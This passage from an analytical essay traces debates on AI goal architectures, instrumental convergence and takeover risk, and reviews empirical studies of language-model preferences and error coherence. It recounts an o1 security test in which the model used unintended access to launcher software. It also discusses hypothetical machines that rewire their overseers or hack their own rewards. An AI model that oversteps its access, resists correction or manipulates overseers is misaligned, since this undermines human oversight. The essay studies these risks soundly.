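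His alternative was a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", based on the neural-network research of the 1980s. It consists of many small elements, which may mean nothing individually, linked by weak constraints. A weak constraint is a preference that the system can override, such as "if this is a face, there are probably two eyes". The elements adjust until together they satisfy the constraints as well as they can. Motivation would work the same way, so no single badly worded statement could make the whole system go wrong.

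Loosemore argued that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion people had minds that worked by weak constraints. This is a fair warning against calling any behaviour of future AI inevitable, but it assumes that human minds do work this way, which is still a theory. Human history also suggests that such minds can do terrible things.

### The machine that knows it is wrong

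Loosemore mainly objected that the scenarios rely on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine that has reached a conclusion can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, whatever people tell it. He argued that a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, that its knowledge and probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. If the Nanny's programmers tell it that the drip plan comes from a design error, the scenario works only if it replies, in effect, "I don't care." Loosemore thought no coherent mind could know it was fallible and still behave like this.

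Loosemore concluded that a logical AI would notice the contradiction and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system, so that even the worst-designed one would be safe. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a reworked version of the argument, he said more cautiously that the AI would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

This reverses Omohundro's argument, because here a utility maximiser turns itself into a system of many competing constraints. But a maximiser that judges changes by its present goal has a reason to repair its faulty reasoning, but not to replace the goal.

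Writers who shared Yudkowsky's view had answered an earlier form of Loosemore's argument in 2013. They argued that understanding what the designers meant doesn't give a machine a motive to do it. The Nanny can admit that it is fallible and still go ahead. When its programmers protest, it correctly concludes that they wanted something else, but this doesn't lower the drip plan's score if the Nanny's goal doesn't depend on what they wanted. Similarly, people understand that sexual desire exists because it led to offspring, and they use contraception anyway.

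Loosemore treats two kinds of mistake as one. A machine that believes the drip will make people healthy is wrong about a fact, and evidence can correct it. A machine that knows the drip will ruin people's lives, but is built to count only pleasure, has made no error of fact or logic, though its goal is a mistake by the programmers' standards. Loosemore's contradiction would arise if the machine's goal was to carry out its programmers' intentions and it ignored evidence of those intentions.

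Telling the machine "Do what we mean" may not work, because the programmers have to put that instruction into an early version that may not understand it. Whatever the early version takes the instruction to mean will determine how the machine develops. A superintelligence could explain how to write the instruction properly, but the programmers need that explanation before a superintelligence exists.

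Loosemore also argued that a machine so confused about human pleasure would be equally confused about everything else, and would never become powerful. But a machine that thinks a huge electric current is harmless will burn out its circuits and have to learn better, while one that pursues pleasure alone may do very well in the world, so nothing forces it to change.

The reply shows that the Nanny is coherent, but not that anybody would build it. A reader who defended Loosemore argued that designers would naturally connect a system's goals with the knowledge it keeps updating, and would need extra effort to keep them apart. CogPrime and NARS are evidence for this, since both store their goals in the same form and the same memory as their beliefs.

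### "Make people happy" in two kinds of machine

Suppose somebody tells both kinds of machine to "make people happy". Each has to choose between putting everyone on a dopamine drip and opening clinics and parks.

The programmers have defined happiness in the goal stack as the average level of pleasure that brain scans show, on a scale from 0 to 10. The drip would score 9.9 and the clinics 7, so the machine chooses the drip. If people protest, it plans for resistance, but it still chooses the drip unless resistance is likely to lower the drip's score by more than 2.9 points.

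The programmers might add a check on the machine's plans, but, as in Yudkowsky's comic dialogue, the machine could win their approval by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check with its programmers first would rewire them before asking. The answer depends on how the check works:

- If approval adds 5 points to a plan's score, the drip with forced approval scores 14.9 and the clinics with honest approval score 12. The machine rewires the programmers, as Yudkowsky feared.
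- If no plan may start until the programmers approve it, rewiring them is also a plan and needs their approval first. Loosemore's objection is then correct.

The second kind of check is safer, but Hibbard noted that an agent seeking to maximise utility subject to constraints will choose actions that remove the constraints.

In the other machine, the instruction activates many constraints learned from people. Here are five of them, with invented weights. Each plan gets a mark on each constraint, from −1 (completely violates it) to 1 (completely satisfies it).

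| Constraint | Weight | Drip | Clinics and parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People feel pleasure | 10 | 1 | 0.4 |
| People say they want it | 6 | −1 | 0.8 |
| People can work, love and raise children | 6 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Nobody uses force | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| It fits what the programmers said they meant | 5 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | −15 | 25.5 |

The machine opens clinics. An error in one weight makes little difference. If the weight on pleasure were 20 instead of 10, the drip would total −5 and the clinics 29.5. The machine would choose the drip only if that weight were above 77.5, nearly eight times too high. Protests also count directly, because they lower the drip's score for what people want, whereas in the goal stack they matter only as an obstacle.

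The table simplifies Loosemore's system, in which thousands of elements would adjust to one another without necessarily calculating a total. It still shows that weak constraints don't rule out maximisation, since choosing the plan with the highest total is maximising. If the weights never changed, the machine in the table would have a fixed utility function with five terms instead of one. Loosemore's system fits the utility-maximiser assumption less well than that machine does, because its constraints depend on context and change as it learns.

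Loosemore was therefore right that extreme literalness depends on the architecture. Whether one badly worded sentence can cause a disaster and what effect a protest has also depend on it.

But every constraint in the table had to come from somewhere. A machine that understands people perfectly but has no constraint about their wishes will ignore those wishes, just as the goal stack does. If only the pleasure constraint had formed, the machine would choose the drip whatever the weight. Thousands of constraints protect against independent errors, but they help much less if the machine learned them all from the same poor source, because they may all be wrong in the same direction.

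Yudkowsky's point about classification also applies to both machines. Their training examples alone don't determine how they should treat cases unlike them. Both machines can also change the people whose opinions they use. If the drip made people say they wanted it, the second machine's table would begin to favour it. Hibbard's rule of asking people as they are now would help with either design, but the designers would have to build it in.

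## How the goal designs entered the general risk argument, and whether it holds for trained systems

Loosemore accused writers on AI risk of assuming that an AI would have a written goal and a component that maximises it. Yudkowsky had designed such a machine in 2001, but by 2012 he and Bostrom were making claims about advanced AI of any design. Whether those claims still depend on a written goal matters today because nobody writes a goal into a language model's code.

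### From one design to "AIs"

The chapter whose draft Hibbard had criticised was published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) warned against generalising about AIs, because any two designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He argued that researchers should instead choose one particular system whose good effects they can justifiably predict, just as engineers can design a bridge that will carry 30-ton vehicles even though they can't say whether an arbitrary structure would.

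The same chapter introduced a concept that covers every design, the optimisation process, which is a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces" and so produces coherent effects in the world. Yudkowsky's example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict where the car will end up. He called the region into which a process steers the future its target. Natural selection counts as an optimisation process, though it has no mind and stores no goal. Elsewhere he proposed measuring a process's power in bits. A process with 20 bits can hit a target that covers about a millionth of the possibilities.

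A target in this sense is what an observer infers from a system's results, like the 73 degrees of the old thermostat, whereas the supergoal of *Creating Friendly AI* was something a programmer put into the AI and the AI consulted. This makes the concept very general, but a system that merely has a target, like the thermostat, may have no reason to resist a rewrite. Yet later in the chapter, an unFriendly AI with advanced nanotechnology rearranges all the matter in the solar system to suit its target. An AI that did this would have to keep its target while its powers grew enormously, and the definition of an optimisation process doesn't guarantee that.

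Yudkowsky did discuss how an AI might keep its goals. People often told him that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint. He gave much the same answer as in 2001, that an AI able to change its motives would not necessarily want to. Against accidental changes, he pointed to how engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors. A human guides a theorem-proving program through the intermediate steps, and a simple checker confirms each one. An AI that combined the human's and the program's abilities might stay "knowably stable" through many rewrites, and he cited Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a related idea. He thus treated stability in this chapter as something a careful builder might achieve.

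Four years later it had become a forecast. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the Singularity Institute's position, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote, citing Omohundro's paper: "Many AIs will converge toward a tendency to maximize some goal." They added that most utility functions should be stable under reflection, provided that the AI can correctly foresee the results of modifying itself. The Gödel machine appears again, as a "toy" model of the safe systems that theorists should develop. The paper thus used the designs of the 2000s to describe what a careful group should build, and Omohundro's argument to claim that careless groups would end up with something similar but with the wrong goal.

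That claim therefore has the same gaps that Bales and Thornley later found in the argument about exploitation. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave one other reason for it, that AIs developed under evolutionary pressure would acquire values that maximise reproduction. Human use of contraception is evidence against this, because humans also evolved under such pressure.

### What Bostrom's two theses assume

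In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the general argument more carefully. His orthogonality thesis, which Goertzel disputed, separates final goals from "intelligence", by which Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His instrumental convergence thesis is his version of the claim about convergent subgoals. He discussed five such subgoals and gave exceptions to each.

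| What many agents would want | Why it helps | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| To survive | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Copies of the agent could do the work |
| To keep its final goals | A later self with the same goals will serve them | Others can see its goals and will reward it for changing them |
| To think better | Better decisions achieve more | Reliable expert advice is available, or thinking costs too much |
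| To improve technology | The same inputs yield more | Developing the technology costs more than it returns |
| To gain resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | Rivals already hold what is within reach |

The exceptions make this a more cautious theory than Omohundro's. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent might resist. He gave the example of filling in a tax return, which most people have good reason to do but no drive to do. He also disagreed with Omohundro about consistency, seeing no strong general reason for an agent to remove every incoherence in its beliefs. An agent that never bets, or that expects to meet no bookmakers who could exploit its incoherent beliefs, loses little by keeping them and has less thinking to do.

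Bostrom's theory therefore lacks Omohundro's account of how a system comes to have a utility function. It begins with agents that already have final goals. He wrote that "one can easily conceive" of an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

Bostrom moves from a chosen goal to a general property when he describes three ways people might predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers "successfully engineer the goal system" so that it stably pursues a goal they chose, people can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may keep human motives. Even without detailed knowledge of its final goals, people can predict that it will seek the five things in the table. This last prediction doesn't depend on which final goals the agent has, but it still assumes that the agent has some,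 keeps them separate from its means, and chooses its actions by them.

Bostrom noted that an agent has a reason to protect only its final goals, since it will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. The theory that agents protect their goals predicts which goals a chess robot will protect, but it makes no clear prediction for NARS, however intelligent NARS becomes, because NARS does not separate final goals from subgoals.

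People are a similar case. Bostrom acknowledged that they often let their final goals drift, as when someone decides to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. He suggested several ways to fit this into the theory. For example, people may not know exactly what their goals are, or they may want to become a certain kind of person. These suggestions are reasonable, but in 2012 humans were the only general intelligences anyone had observed, and the theory seemed to need extra explanations to cover them.

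Bostrom also made clear that the orthogonality thesis implies nothing about how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. He treated that as a separate problem. Several critics thought the two questions were connected, because the way a machine gets its goals affects what sort of goals it can have.

### A goal too complex to write down

The philosopher Steve Petersen took up this point in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), a reply to Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom had agreed that programmers cannot write human happiness in code, and Petersen argued that "maximise paperclips" is nearly as hard to write. Somebody has to settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world. They also have to settle whether an object counts if it could never hold paper, because all the paper and people have become paperclips. If a paperclip must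 have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

Petersen concluded that a superintelligence with a goal of any complexity would have to learn it. He thought the formal designs had hidden this problem, and he named Hutter's AIXI as one of the leading approaches that take the specification of the goal for granted.

Learning a final goal is puzzling, however. If the machine revises the goal for a reason, then whatever supplied the reason seems to be its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen answered with specificationism, a theory from ethics on which people reason about ends by making vague ones more specific. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, he may be working out what he had wanted all along or acquiring a better goal, and Petersen doubted that there is a sharp line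 between the two. The process is guided by coherence, meaning how well the agent's beliefs and goals fit together. Bostrom favoured a somewhat similar method, in which the machine would assign probabilities to many possible utility functions and average over them, as the AI in *Creating Friendly AI* averaged over its descriptions of Friendliness.

Petersen then tried to derive ethics from this argument. A coherent agent plans with its future selves. For software that can copy and divide itself, the line between a future self and a descendant is blurred, so the agent must treat both as carrying on the same project. Petersen argued that the project also extends back to the designers who began it, and through them to everyone whose goals shaped theirs. A machine that tried to make all those goals cohere would be doing something very like ethical reasoning. He put the chance that superintelligences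 would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His summary of the argument has six steps, and a reader who was 82% sure of each, given the ones before, would get about the same figure.

The backward step is the weakest. An agent has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will carry them out. It has no matching reason to adopt its predecessors' goals, even if it knows exactly what they were. If the machine's goal is still unsettled, its designers' intentions could help to settle it, but only if the learning process treats them as the thing to be learned. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics was an attempt to arrange this, which he did not expect to happen automatically.

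Petersen conceded another gap in his argument. Someone might specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, with tolerances for each, and a machine built to maximise those objects would have nothing to learn about its goal. His argument did not rule out that people would then be "in serious trouble".

### Single-goal maximisers and reward learners

In the 2018 book chapter *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues made the charge about architecture more directly. They observed that discussions of AI safety often assume a "goal maximizer" with a single goal, citing *Creating Friendly AI* as the source. Humans seem to work differently. When an action gets a hungry animal some food, its brain releases dopamine, which makes the animal more likely to repeat the action. Things that predict a reward become rewarding themselves, which is how people come to want money. Such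 a system pursues a mixture of goals that exist only in the relative strength of its rewards.

The two kinds of system go wrong in different ways. Herd and colleagues distinguished four ways in which a machine's effective goals could change.

| Change | Example | Single fixed goal | Human-like reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift: its preferences change | A person learns to like mushrooms | Ruled out | Likely |
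| Representation drift: it interprets the same goal differently | Someone decides that cows count as pets | Potentially catastrophic | Much milder |
| Motivation hacking: it edits its own rewards | A person has a device for constant ecstasy implanted | Avoidable in principle | Likely |
| Representation hacking: it edits or deceives its picture of the world | A lover of rabbits settles for simulated ones | Avoidable if the goal rules out simulations | Hard to avoid |

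A fixed goal suffers from representation drift because its words or concepts must keep their meaning while the rest of the machine's knowledge changes. Even a goal as simple as making diamonds, with diamonds defined as an arrangement of carbon atoms, could go wrong when the machine learns about quarks. A reward learner has some protection. In an example from Herd and colleagues, a Christian who helps the poor out of faith and then loses the faith will often go on helping, because helping has become worthwhile in itself. Wang called this process goal alienation, and here it makes the system safer.

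A machine with a fixed goal also needs more computation to choose an action, because it has to predict the outcome of each option and score it against the goal. A reward learner can act on a stored estimate of how well similar actions have turned out. Herd and colleagues suspected that even choosing what to think about next would be too slow without such estimates. They suggested a hybrid that uses stored estimates to choose its thoughts and predicted outcomes to choose its actions, but they expected people to build something like a brain sooner.

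They still accepted that AI smarter than humans could be very dangerous, and they thought a reward learner that hacked its own motivation might eliminate people just to avoid interference. But they disputed the claim that the danger takes only one form. An AI safety plan that guards against a maximiser protecting its goal could miss a machine whose goals change over time.

### Services instead of an agent

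In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) doubted that advanced AI had to be a single agent of either kind. He noted that developers automate tasks, including more and more of the tasks in AI research itself. The result could be a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded job with the time and resources it is given. One service might translate, another design circuits and a third test the designs. Together they could become better than people at everything, including creating new services, without any of them having a long-term goal for the world.

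Drexler's picture breaks a link between goals and power that most of the earlier designs had built in. In a seed AI or a Gödel machine, the system that improves also has the goal, so it becomes better able to pursue that goal as it improves. In Drexler's picture, the improvement happens across a whole industry. A service may optimise very hard over possible circuits without optimising over possible futures. He also argued that a system made of services is not a utility maximiser even if each of its parts is one, much as Bales's company board had circular preferences although none of its members did.

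The usual objection to Drexler's account is that people will want agents. A customer who can hand over a whole project will not want to order many separate services and fit the results together, and companies have since built AI agents that work through long tasks by themselves. Drexler's account allows for agents as one more product. An agent that works on a project for a week and then stops is still doing a bounded job, but that limit gives less protection as jobs become longer and vaguer. The important question is whether the agent carries anything like a goal of its own from one job to the next.

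### The reply from competence

Yudkowsky's idea of an optimisation process suggests a reply to all these critics. A friend driving to the airport keeps correcting course after closed roads and missed turnings until the car arrives. A system that reliably gets difficult things done in a changing world has to do something similar, whether or not its goal is stored in any particular place. On this view the danger comes from competence, and the written goals of the 2000s were only the easiest way to describe that danger.

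In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) restated the argument for trained systems. They argue that developers today grow an AI more than they design it. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can identify a goal by inspecting the result. But they argue that training that rewards success on hard problems also strengthens whatever helps the system succeed, such as persistence and a readiness to work around obstacles, so the system comes to behave as if it wanted things, whether or not it feels anything.

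One cited example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The task was to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had not started because of a mistake by the testers. Although nobody had trained it specifically to do this, the model searched the network, found that another mistake had given it access to the software that launches the programs, and used that software to start the target with a command that printed the text.

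The book's other main claim is that a trained AI will not want what its trainers intended. Evolution rewarded human ancestors for eating energy-rich food, but their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners. A trained AI's preferences would likewise be only loosely and unpredictably connected to what training rewarded, and satisfying them would give a powerful system little reason to keep people alive.

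This version of the argument no longer needs a programmer's goal, a theorem about consistent preferences or a machine that rewrites itself. It does need a reason to think that a system competent at a task will also have a lasting aim beyond it. The o1 model steered towards a result that its testers had set, and the task ended when it printed the text. The friend drives to the airport because somebody asked, and would drive to the station tomorrow if asked. A catastrophe of the kind in the book requires a system with a target that nobody gave it, that outlasts the task and that concerns the world at large.

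Training might well produce a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A model uses the same weights for every task, so a habit that helps with thousands of tasks, such as gaining access to more machines, could become such a goal. Herd and colleagues described the same mechanism in humans. But the mechanism tends to produce many preferences of different strengths rather than one fixed ranking, and whether any of them becomes a lasting aim depends on the results of training. The book makes its case mostly through parables and analogies. Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure whether models have consistent preferences and whether their mistakes point in a consistent direction, both of which bear on that case.

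### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claimed that large language models develop something like a utility function. They wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from sums of money for the model to events in world politics, and asked models to choose between two at a time. They put each question many times and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices, using a standard statistical model:

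P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose x has an average of 1.5, y has 0.5 and z has −0.5, and each varies by 0.5. The model should then choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84%, and x over z 98%. If it instead usually chose z over x, like Omohundro's traveller going round three cities, no set of utilities would fit.

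The fit was better for more capable models. The largest models made circular choices less than 1% of the time. The stronger models also valued a gamble at close to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, as an expected-utility maximiser would. When asked questions with no listed options, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Some of the values were unwelcome. For example, the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued lives in some countries several times more than lives in others.

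This is the best evidence that a utility function can describe a trained system to which nobody gave one. Because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes beforehand, the models could have failed the test. But choosing between sentences is very different from acting in the world. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can reproduce common human preferences, such as preferring a saved life to a lost mug, and a larger model does this more reliably. Its rankings could become more consistent for that reason alone, without becoming aims that it acts on. The answers to open questions are only slightly closer to action.

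The method also hides some inconsistency. If a model always picked whichever option came first, asking in both orders would give 50% for every pair, and the analysis would treat the model as indifferent. Similarly, a model that chooses x 90% of the time under one phrasing and 20% under another averages 55%, a mild preference that it shows under neither phrasing.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found this kind of instability in tests of language models' cultural values. The models' answers changed with the format of the question, their positions on some values did not predict their positions on others, and instructions to adopt a particular culture's outlook had erratic effects. They also re-examined Mazeika and colleagues' finding about lives in different countries, which came from forcing the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues let the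 model say that it had no preference, it usually did. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorsed with the choices they made in concrete situations, and reported that a minor change to a prompt's format often reversed a choice.

These results don't quite contradict one another. Mazeika and colleagues asked different questions from their critics, and reported that their rankings were robust to changes in language and wording. A model could rank very unequal outcomes consistently but choose at random between nearly equal ones, which would explain why forcing a choice makes such a difference. The critics' results weaken the case for reading small differences as hidden values. Testing the larger claim, that the rankings become more orderly as models improve, requires allowing indifference and looking at what models do over a long task.

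### Steady errors and scattered ones

If a trained system had a settled wrong goal, it should err in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema, Sleight and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and dividing the errors into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. They defined incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

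| The model's answers | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 or 60, equally often | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 50 or 70, equally often | 60 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A maximiser with the wrong goal would err consistently, like a model that always gives the same wrong answer, 60. Researchers tested several leading models on difficult science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding the minimum of a function.

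In all the tasks, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its failures became. Larger models were usually more coherent than small ones on easy questions, but on hard questions they were often equally or less coherent. In the experiment with small networks, increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They did not think this made AI safe, and they recommended more work on badly chosen training rewards.

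Their measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a large one has 10 of each. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the large model has half the variance and its total error is four-fifths lower. For the argument about competence, the fall in total error matters at least as much as the rise in incoherence.

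The tasks were also poorly suited to revealing goals. A model that gets the same chemistry question wrong every time has a misconception, but that isn't evidence of what it would do with more power. An agent with a steady aim can also fail in many different ways, as a weak chess player does when trying to win every game. The test can therefore show that today's failures don't look like those of a competent maximiser, but it can't exclude an aim that appears only in situations it doesn't include.

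Larger models could thus rank outcomes more consistently and still make errors that vary from one attempt to the next on hard problems, as people do. Both studies measured models that stronger ones have since surpassed, so their trends are more useful than their levels. Hägele and colleagues found no trend with size strong enough to suggest that growth alone will remove this variation. They did find that combining a model's answers from several attempts reduced incoherence, because the random errors partly cancelled out. An error that the model makes every time would remain. Developers can use this method when a system can try a task many times before anything depends on the result, but it helps much less with an action that the system can take only once.
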